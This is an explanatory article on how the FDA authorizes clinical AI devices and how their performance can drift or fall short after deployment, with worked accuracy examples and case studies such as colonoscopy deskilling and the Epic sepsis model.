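# Phased Deployment and Postmarket Monitoring of Clinical AI

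## How the FDA authorizes clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that uses an AI model to help diagnose, treat or monitor patients. Radiologists use it to find bleeding on brain scans, cardiologists use it to read heart rhythms, and clinics use it to screen people with diabetes for retinal damage. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of this software as a medical device, and a company usually needs FDA authorization before selling it. The company supports its application with premarket evidence, gathered before sale on a limited set of patients and machines. Hospitals then use the software for years on other patients and machines. One response to this difference is phased deployment, in which a hospital expands its use of a device and its reliance on it in steps, with criteria at each step for continuing, stopping or going back. Another is postmarket monitoring,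 which checks after sale whether the device still performs as its maker claimed.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes a model as a mathematical construct that produces an inference or prediction from new data. An AI-enabled device is the whole product, and the model may be a small part of it. For example, an MRI scanner that uses a neural network to sharpen its images is an AI-enabled device.

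The FDA keeps a public list of the AI medical devices it has authorized. After the September 4, 2026 update, the list had 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The latest decision listed was from June 29, so the list runs about two months behind. A Taiwanese news report of December 5, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), still put the total at more than 1,600. Annual authorizations rose from 6 in 2015 to 114 in 2020 and 335 in 2025, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

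The total is only a rough guide to how many products exist. The FDA cautions on the list's page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive, because staff find entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries. The list also counts some products more than once because each authorization gets its own line. For example, BrightHeart's View Classifier appears for both May 7 and June 5, 2025.

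### When software is a medical device

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other medical purposes. Because this definition depends more on the maker's intention than on the technology, the same model could be a device when a company sells it to detect pneumonia and an ordinary program when the company sells it to sort image files.

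Congress narrowed the definition in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, to leave out some of the software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA explains how it reads the exclusion in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
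- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or offers recommendations on them.
- It allows the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the condition on images and signals, which keeps nearly all radiology AI inside the definition of a device. The condition on independent review is harder to apply. A program that compares a patient's chart with a published guideline and shows the relevant passage beside each suggested drug can meet it, but a neural network that returns a risk score without reasons is unlikely to. The CITI Program, which provides research compliance training, notes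 in its summary of the guidance that software for patients and caregivers is generally a device.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software replaced a 2022 version. Critics of the older version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the FDA was adding conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The FDA will now ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment instead of several options, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). These products are still legally devices, but the agency chooses not to apply the device requirements to them. The FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger's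 *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The article also notes that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

The rules are less clear for models that hospitals build for themselves. The Act exempts licensed practitioners from registering with the FDA if they make devices solely for their own practice, and only those who must register have to notify the agency before marketing a device. It is unclear how far this exemption covers a hospital network that trains a model on its own records and runs it on thousands of patients. In practice, hospitals generally use such models without FDA review and do any testing themselves.

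### The three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from class I (low) to class III (high). The class largely determines what a sponsor, the company applying for authorization, has to show.

Class III devices go through premarket approval (PMA). The sponsor must provide valid scientific evidence, normally including clinical studies, that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The sponsor cannot rely on an earlier product's record.

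De Novo classification is for new types of devices with low or moderate risk. A device with no precedent automatically goes into class III, but its sponsor can file a De Novo request to have it placed in a lower class. The sponsor must show that the rules for all devices, such as those on labeling and manufacturing quality, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, together with special controls written for the new type if necessary. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type in class I or II. The product can then serve as a predicate, an existing device with which later sponsors compare their own, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains.

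Most sponsors use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the sponsor's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance states that an AI-enabled device can be substantially equivalent to one without AI if it meets these tests.

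Two products for diabetic eye disease show how one device's De Novo authorization can support another's 510(k) clearance. In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and reports whether an adult with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy. The decision created a device type called retinal diagnostic software. In August 2020 another company, Eyenuk, obtained 510(k) clearance for EyeArt as substantially equivalent to IDx-DR, its predicate. EyeArt used a different algorithm and different cameras, and added a result for sight-threatening disease. But it served the same purpose in similar patients, and Eyenuk had tested its accuracy in its own clinical study. The FDA required comparable safety and effectiveness for that shared purpose, but did not require the two programs to work alike or agree on every patient.

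IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways* reports that 1,553 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA. About 96% of authorizations therefore rest on a comparison with an earlier device. The FDA can also move an entire device type to a lower class. In January 2020 it did so for certain programs that mark suspicious areas on images, including those for breast cancer on mammograms and lung nodules on X-rays. Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* described the change as making clearance easier to get.

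On April 1, 2026, the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Manufacturers would have assessed the risks themselves and drawn up postmarket plans in proportion to them. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reasoned that a finding of substantial equivalence concerns one device and one predicate, and does not establish that the manufacturer is proficient or would follow the same methods next time. The FDA's own records supported this. Over several years, it had put on hold every submission that it eventually cleared under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis, in each case partly because of faults in the performance testing or its results. Many of those manufacturers already held an authorization for similar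 software, which is good reason to think that review catches problems that experience alone does not prevent. The question may not be settled, since the FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of the device center's announcements, lists another Federal Register notice on exempting such software, dated September 16.

### Binding rules and guidance

The FDA's power to compel a manufacturer to do something depends on the kind of document that contains the demand. A statute is a law that Congress passes, and only Congress can change it. A regulation is a rule that the FDA issues under a statute, usually after public comment, and it also binds companies. A special control is a binding requirement for one type of device, which the FDA normally writes into the regulation that defines the type. For example, the special controls for retinal diagnostic software require a sponsor to report several measures of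 accuracy from clinical testing and to provide a training program on taking usable photographs. A product that does not comply no longer qualifies for class II.

FDA guidance explains how the agency currently interprets the law and what it recommends, but it binds neither the FDA nor the public. The word "should" in guidance indicates a recommendation, not a requirement. As the FDA states in the 2025 draft, a company may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. Few sponsors ignore guidance, because they would have to persuade reviewers that their alternative is just as good. Still, the FDA can withdraw guidance at short notice. On January 7, 2026, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

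Draft guidance has even less force than final guidance. The 2025 document, which includes the FDA's recommendations on monitoring plans, is marked "Not for Implementation" on every page. It was still a draft as of October 2026, and finalizing it was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Measures of accuracy

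Whichever route a sponsor takes, the case for a diagnostic device depends heavily on a few statistics that compare the software's output with a reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer. For a suspicious mammogram, the reference standard is often a biopsy. Suppose a program examines 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
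|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the patient | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Program does not flag the patient | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 90 of 135, or 67%.

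Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 27%. Most alarms a clinician saw would then be false, although the program had not changed.

Many programs calculate a score for each patient and flag everyone above a threshold. With a lower threshold, this program might find 95 of the 100 sick patients but also flag 135 of the 900 healthy ones, which would raise sensitivity to 95% and lower specificity to 85%. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting a tie as half. The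 table's 100 sick and 900 healthy patients form 90,000 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.96 means that the sick patient scores higher in 86,400 of them, again counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies. Of the 135 flagged patients, 67% have the disease. If the program's average predicted risk for them was 67%, it is well calibrated for that group; if the average was 90%, it overstates their risk. A program with a good AUC can still be poorly calibrated. Halving every patient's predicted risk would change the calibration but not the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order.

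### Locked and changing models

These figures describe the version of the model that the sponsor tested. A locked model does not change with use, so it gives the same output each time it receives the same input. The manufacturer can still release a new version, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission, unless the FDA has authorized it in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A continuously learning model adjusts itself as it processes new patients' data. It may later behave differently than it did in the premarket study, and copies of the same product at two hospitals could come to behave differently from each other.

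*A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's regulator requires manufacturers to lock self-learning algorithms after sale and forbids automatic updates without new approval. The models that the FDA had authorized by 2019 were also typically locked. Locking keeps the product on sale identical to the one studied, but the patients it is used on may still differ from those in the study.

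### The life-cycle approach

The FDA developed its device rules around products that rarely change, but software developers may want to release improvements every few weeks. The agency first experimented with reviewing the developer. Its 2017 Digital Health Innovation Action Plan launched a pilot called Pre-Cert, in which companies with a record of good practice would get faster reviews. In 2022 the FDA concluded that this approach would need new legislation.

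In a 2019 discussion paper on models that change, the FDA proposed to review a product before sale together with the manufacturer's plan for modifying it, and to expect the manufacturer to track its performance in use. The agency calls this a total product life cycle approach, which means managing a device's risks from design through use to withdrawal instead of concentrating on the decision to allow it onto the market. In a January 2021 action plan, the FDA promised guidance on planned changes, support for common standards of machine learning practice, work on transparency and on methods for detecting bias, and pilot projects on monitoring performance in real use.

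Zhang and colleagues note that the FDA published draft guidance on planned changes in 2023 and finalized it in December 2024. A month later, the agency published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life cycle. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how the approach might extend to generative AI.

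## What validity over time means and how it is lost

Under a life-cycle approach, someone has to judge whether a device still performs as it did when the FDA authorized it. The standard is validity over time, which means that the performance claims behind the authorization remain true for the patients and settings where clinicians now use the device. A locked model can lose validity without any change to its code, because its performance also depends on those patients and settings.

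A hypothetical program finds bleeding on head CT scans, with a claimed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%. The claim is about a device (version 2.1 of the program), a population (adults with a recent head injury), a setting (emergency departments with certain scanners) and a use (moving suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue). If a hospital starts using the program on children, or if doctors start sending patients home based on a negative result, the original study cannot show that the claim still holds.

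Even the device can be hard to identify precisely if it relies on a language model that another company updates. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, discuss AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other AI systems. They argue that a supplier's update creates a new version of the judge even if the product name stays the same. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, cite an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4, an older model, the same radiology examination questions several months apart. Its answers differed 25.5% of the time. Some of this variation may have been random, since language models can also give different answers to the same question on the same day.

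### Accuracy on a test set, reliability and benefit

Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show whether a model remains valid over time. A manufacturer that reruns a locked model on its original test set will get the original result, however much the patients in hospitals have changed. A test set that mixes patients from different years can also make a model look more accurate than it would be on later patients. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, using records from a Boston hospital for 2001 to 2012 to test models that predict death in intensive care. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) had an AUC of 0.82 when they shuffled the years together, but averaged 0.76 when they trained it on earlier years and tested it on later ones.

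Software is reliable if it runs without crashing and computes what its designers specified. Reliable software can still give wrong risk estimates, for example if a laboratory starts reporting a result in different units. A server failure can leave a hospital without the program for a day, but it does not make the program's estimates less accurate.

Accurate AI benefits patients only if clinicians act on its output and that action helps. AI that marks polyps during colonoscopy has led doctors to find more adenomas, growths that can become cancer. But according to the September 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomized trial has yet shown that this AI reduces colorectal cancer or deaths from the disease.

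### Changes in patients and diseases

Let x stand for a model's inputs, such as a patient's age and laboratory results, and y for the outcome, such as whether the patient has a disease. Then p(x) describes how common different kinds of patients are, p(y) is the prevalence of the disease, and p(y|x) is the probability of disease for a patient with inputs x. Drift is a change in any of these over time.

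Guan and colleagues give an example of each kind of shift. Applying a model trained on elderly patients to a younger group changes p(x) (covariate shift). An outbreak raises p(y) (label shift). A new guideline that redefines which patients count as having a disease changes p(y|x) (concept shift).

In practice these changes overlap. If a disease becomes rarer but looks the same in those who have it, p(y) falls, and so does p(y|x), because a patient with given findings is now less likely to have the disease.

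A fall in prevalence also lowers positive predictive value, sometimes steeply. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 10% of patients have the disease. Among 1,000 patients, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who are healthy, so its positive predictive value is 50%. If prevalence falls to 2%, it correctly flags 18 of 20 sick patients and wrongly flags 98 of 980 healthy ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged patients are sick, so the positive predictive value falls to about 15.5%, although the model has not changed.

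The same answer follows from the odds of disease. A positive result multiplies those odds by sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.9/0.1 = 9. At 10% prevalence, a positive result raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50%. At 2% prevalence, it raises them from 1:49 to 9:49, a probability of 15.5%.

Whether this program has lost its validity depends on what its manufacturer claimed. A claim of 90% sensitivity and specificity is still true, but a claim that half of flagged patients have the disease is now false. A clinician who learned to trust the alarms when half were true now gets about five false alarms for every true one.

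The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed when prevalence changes, but they may not. If a disease becomes rarer because better prevention has removed the severe cases, the remaining cases will be milder and probably harder to detect.

### Long-term studies of drift

Much of the early evidence concerns calibration. Davis and colleagues (2017) studied seven models for predicting acute kidney injury in hospital patients over nine years. According to Guan and colleagues' summary, the models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks became less accurate. Both the rate of kidney injury and its relation to the predictors had changed. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, describes the same pattern in models predicting death within 30 days of admission to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Calibration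 drifted less in random forests and neural networks than in regression models.

Drift does not always matter in practice. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, from 2024, examined models for acute kidney injury, sepsis and delirium. Their AUCs held steady over the years. Calibration shifted for the sepsis and delirium models, but this did not affect their usefulness in a decision curve analysis, which weighs true alarms against false ones at different thresholds. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, they will treat a patient whether the model puts the risk at 60% or 70%.

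More recently, Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, tracked four AI systems for 18 to 24 months in one large healthcare organization where clinicians were already using them. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds in that time. Kopanitsa measured calibration partly by its slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, the model might predict a risk near 100% for patients whose actual risk is 75% (*Perioperative risk scores*).

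| System | AUC before deployment | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope before deployment | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialty clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 30-day outcome from CT and MRI | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

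All four systems got worse. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, calibration slipped within months while the AUC barely moved, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed late. The imaging system's AUC, by contrast, fell by 0.03 in the first six months. These results show that a model can pass validation and get worse within two years without anyone altering it, though four systems in one organization are too few to establish how common such declines are.

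### Faults in the data pipeline

A model receives only a record of the patient, and the way data are recorded can change even when the patients do not. The Boston hospital that Nestor and colleagues studied replaced its intensive care records system in 2008. The old system stored heart rate under code 211 and the new one under code 220045. A model trained on the old system's raw codes would no longer receive those inputs after the switch, and the same measurements would arrive under codes that were not in its training data.

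Nestor and colleagues used 21,877 intensive care stays and retrained their models each year on all earlier data, but the random forest's AUC for predicting death still fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. They then had experts group the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart rate codes fed the same input. This cut the largest fall to 0.06 for predicting death, and from 0.10 to 0.03 for predicting long stays. The grouping took manual work specific to one database, and a hospital with other software would have to repeat it. The researchers tested the models only on old records, and no doctor used them.

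Kopanitsa's study suggests that less dramatic faults also matter in deployed systems. Missing inputs became more common over time, especially recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished notes. Across the four systems, the standardized association between missing inputs and a lower calibration slope ranged from 0.21 to 0.42. For changes in patient demographics, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.06, small enough to be due to chance. These associations do not prove that missing data caused the decline, but they suggest that a hospital that watches only for changes in its patient population could overlook a more important problem in its records.

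A single bad input can also cause harm. Guan and colleagues distinguish gradual drift from anomalies, such as an unreadable image or an extreme laboratory value, which can produce a confident but wrong prediction for one patient without changing average performance.

### Changes in how clinicians work

Many devices advise a clinician, so whether a claim about their use holds depends partly on what the clinician does. Suppose a program finds 90 of 100 polyps and the doctor finds 8 of the 10 it misses, so together they miss 2. If the doctor comes to rely on the program and finds only 5 of those 10, together they miss 5, even though the program's accuracy has not changed. A doctor who is used to the program may also find fewer polyps when it is switched off.

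In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this second effect at four centers in Poland. The centers introduced AI for polyp detection in late 2021, then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

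This result matters because doctors with higher adenoma detection rates prevent more cancers. But the study was retrospective, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The fall in detection persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but more than a third of patients had no recorded reason for the examination. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look better in randomized trials than it is, because exposure to it weakens the doctors' unaided performance in the comparison group. Alternatively, the later patients may have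 had fewer adenomas.

Two other studies found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for the mix of patients, the final rate was not significantly different from the initial one. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) assigned patients to rooms with or without AI over three years and found no decline in detection in the rooms without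 AI.

The results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect might exist while doctors are using AI and fade after they stop. The Norwegian study was also too small to rule out a modest loss, and in the Japanese study three years of ordinary practice could have hidden one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no direct evidence of deskilling other than the Polish study.

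Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, interpret the finding as skill reallocation. When AI reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practice that part less and focus on other parts. They consider this unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling periods of practice with it off. Budzyń and two coauthors replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

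### Hard cases

A program's inputs can change without making it less accurate. Suppose the average age of patients whose scans go through the CT program falls from 65 to 50. If the program detects bleeding equally well at both ages, and its authorized population includes both, it is still valid. The shift is a reason to check the program, but not evidence of failure. A fall in AUC doesn't necessarily mean a model has failed either. If a hospital's new patients all have similar risks, they are harder to rank, so AUC can fall even when the model predicts each risk correctly.

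Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same. Suppose the program with 90% sensitivity and specificity is used on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and a new guideline then widens the definition to include 50 more. The program flags only 5 of those 50, because it still flags 10% of patients who were healthy under the old definition. It now detects 95 of 150 cases, so its sensitivity has dropped to 63%. Monitoring the inputs would not detect this drop, and the positive predictive value would rise slightly, from 50% to 53%. The original accuracy figures still hold for the old definition, but clinicians now use the program to find the disease as the new guideline defines it, and it is no longer valid for that use.

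A change in treatment can remove a program's benefit without affecting its accuracy. For example, a program might identify a mutation from images of a tumor so that oncologists can give a particular drug to patients who have it. If a better drug later arrives that works with or without the mutation, the program still identifies the mutation accurately, but the result no longer affects anyone's treatment. The program remains valid if the manufacturer claimed only accuracy, but a claim that using it prolongs life is no longer true.

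Some would count both a loss of accuracy and a loss of benefit as a loss of validity. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that measurement theory treats the consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Separating the two is still practical because retraining can restore lost accuracy but cannot make an accurate answer useful again.

### When a device changes the outcomes it predicts

The hardest case is a device whose alerts succeed. A warning of deterioration is meant to prompt treatment that prevents the deterioration, and when it does, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes such predictions as intended to invalidate themselves.

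Suppose a program flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. When doctors begin to act on the alerts, treatment keeps 20 of those 40 from deteriorating, and the measured positive predictive value falls from 40% to 20%. The same fall could occur because the program has become worse at identifying patients at risk of deteriorating.

| | Before doctors act on alerts | Treatment saves 20 patients | The program gets worse and treatment saves nobody |
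|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 | 30 of 900 |
| All patients who deteriorate | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Measured positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 40% |

If the manufacturer claimed that 40% of flagged patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, the claim is still true when treatment saves 20 of them. However, the hospital cannot observe this. Its records show 80 flagged patients who did not deteriorate and do not distinguish the 20 whom treatment saved from the 60 who would not have deteriorated anyway. A fall in the total number of deteriorations is some evidence that treatment works, but the total would also fall if the hospital began admitting healthier patients. The hospital can check more directly by comparing similar patients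 whose doctors do and do not see the output.

This problem also affects how to interpret Kopanitsa's results. Clinicians could see the output of all four systems. If they treated patients with high scores more intensively, those patients would have had fewer bad outcomes than predicted, which would lower both the calibration slope and the AUC. Some of the measured decline could therefore reflect successful treatment. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a model that assesses patients with suspected heart attacks, likewise warns that deploying the model can reduce its measured performance.

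A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a high chance of death. If doctors respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction, which will then be recorded as correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can harm patients in this way without any loss of measured accuracy. It also notes that a decline in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign of benefit.

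Retraining on such records can make a model worse. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research in which simple updating degraded models whose predictions had influenced the outcomes. In the example above, a new model trained on the later records would estimate a 20% risk, instead of 40%, for patients like the 100 flagged ones. If the hospital's alert threshold were 30%, many of these patients would no longer trigger an alert and could miss the treatment that had lowered the earlier patients' risk.

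## The gap between premarket evidence and performance in hospitals

A device can also fall short of its maker's claims on its first day in a hospital, before any drift has occurred. The claims come from a premarket study, where conditions are usually easier than in ordinary practice.

### What premarket studies measure

Manufacturers usually test a diagnostic device on archived data. They collect scans or records from a few hospitals, ask experts to determine the right answer for each case, run the locked model and calculate its accuracy. Some add a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same cases with and without the software. This can show whether the output helps doctors reach the right answer, but the doctors know they are in a study and no patient's care depends on what they decide.

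Suppose a company tests a program for finding bleeding on head CT scans, using 400 archived scans from three university hospitals. It chooses 200 scans with bleeding and 200 without, to get enough examples of bleeding without collecting thousands of scans. The program flags 180 of the scans with bleeding and 10 of those without, so about 95% of its alarms are correct. At a hospital where only 4.5% of head scans show bleeding, about 46% of its alarms would be correct with the same sensitivity and specificity.

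The program's accuracy in premarket tests may not carry over to the hospital. The hospital's scanner may produce noisier images than those in the test set, and more of its patients may have small bleeds or scars from earlier surgery. Even an accurate program may not help patients. If a single radiologist reads each overnight scan as it arrives, moving a scan to the front of the queue saves no time. Radiologists who have seen many false alarms may start ignoring the true ones. An earlier diagnosis also won't help a patient who needs a surgeon if none is available.

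The mix of cases can have a large effect on measured sensitivity. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites an evaluation in which commercial stroke software detected more than 87.3% of blockages in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, but only 69.2% in the smaller branches beyond it. At those rates, sensitivity would be about 84% on a test set with 80% of its blockages in the first segment and about 78% at a hospital with an even split.

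### How many devices have public trials

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., *PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026) reviews the AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, and counts how many have stronger public evidence.

| | Devices | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
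| Results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centered outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

The researchers took the devices from the FDA's list and a catalog from the American College of Radiology. They ran an automated search of PubMed for each device's name together with outcome terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also extracted trial identifiers from the FDA's public summaries of 510(k) clearances, checked them by hand, and searched PubMed for papers linked to those trials. They counted a trial's main outcome as patient-centered if it was something like death, stroke, readmission, quality of life or the ability to carry out daily activities.

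The main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of the 34 trials, and a measure of process, such as workflow efficiency, in three. Most trials were small, with 25 enrolling no more than 500 people, and only nine reported results for any subgroup. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three trials, while cardiology had 126 devices and 12 trials.

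The title's claim that only three devices were "actually tested" on patient outcomes is stronger than this method supports. The search could miss a trial that the FDA's summary did not cite, for example because it began after clearance, if papers about the trial did not use the device's listed name. It almost certainly missed MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening that used FDA-authorized software and is listed on ClinicalTrials.gov. None of the review's 34 trials is known to have taken place entirely in one country outside the United States, as MASAI did. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not open every FDA summary, did not systematically look for unregistered studies and could not see manufacturers' private tests. The count of 34 may also be too high, because their table classifies four of the trials as retrospective.

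The review shows that a hospital choosing an AI product can rarely look up whether patients do better with it. It does not show that AI devices have weaker evidence than other products cleared through 510(k), because it has no comparison group of devices without AI. A device without a public trial may still work well, and some devices hardly need one. Few people would ask for a mortality trial before using software that sharpens MRI images, for example.

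Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives for the shortage. A 510(k) clearance does not normally require a prospective trial, insurers cover cleared devices without evidence on outcomes, and investors reward clearance. By the time a trial ends, the company may have replaced the version that was tested. The researchers propose retrospective tests on diverse patients before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and, after clearance, trials of at least 2,000 patients that measure patient-centered outcomes.

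### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented gap concerns a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Its maker, Epic Systems, supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals. Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and released it in 2018. The model gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. None of the evaluations below mentions an FDA authorization for it, so its history is evidence about software that hospitals adopt based on the maker's figures, and provides little evidence about FDA review.

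In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis model's alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day (9%). Three weeks after, it flagged 1,363 of 6,634 (21%). Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were fewer and sicker on average. The drop in patients alone would have raised the share flagged to 14%. The study did not measure accuracy, so the model may have become worse or may have correctly flagged more patients in danger.

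*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in June 2021, measured the model's accuracy in 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, before the pandemic. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, of which only 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. It missed 67% of sepsis cases. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

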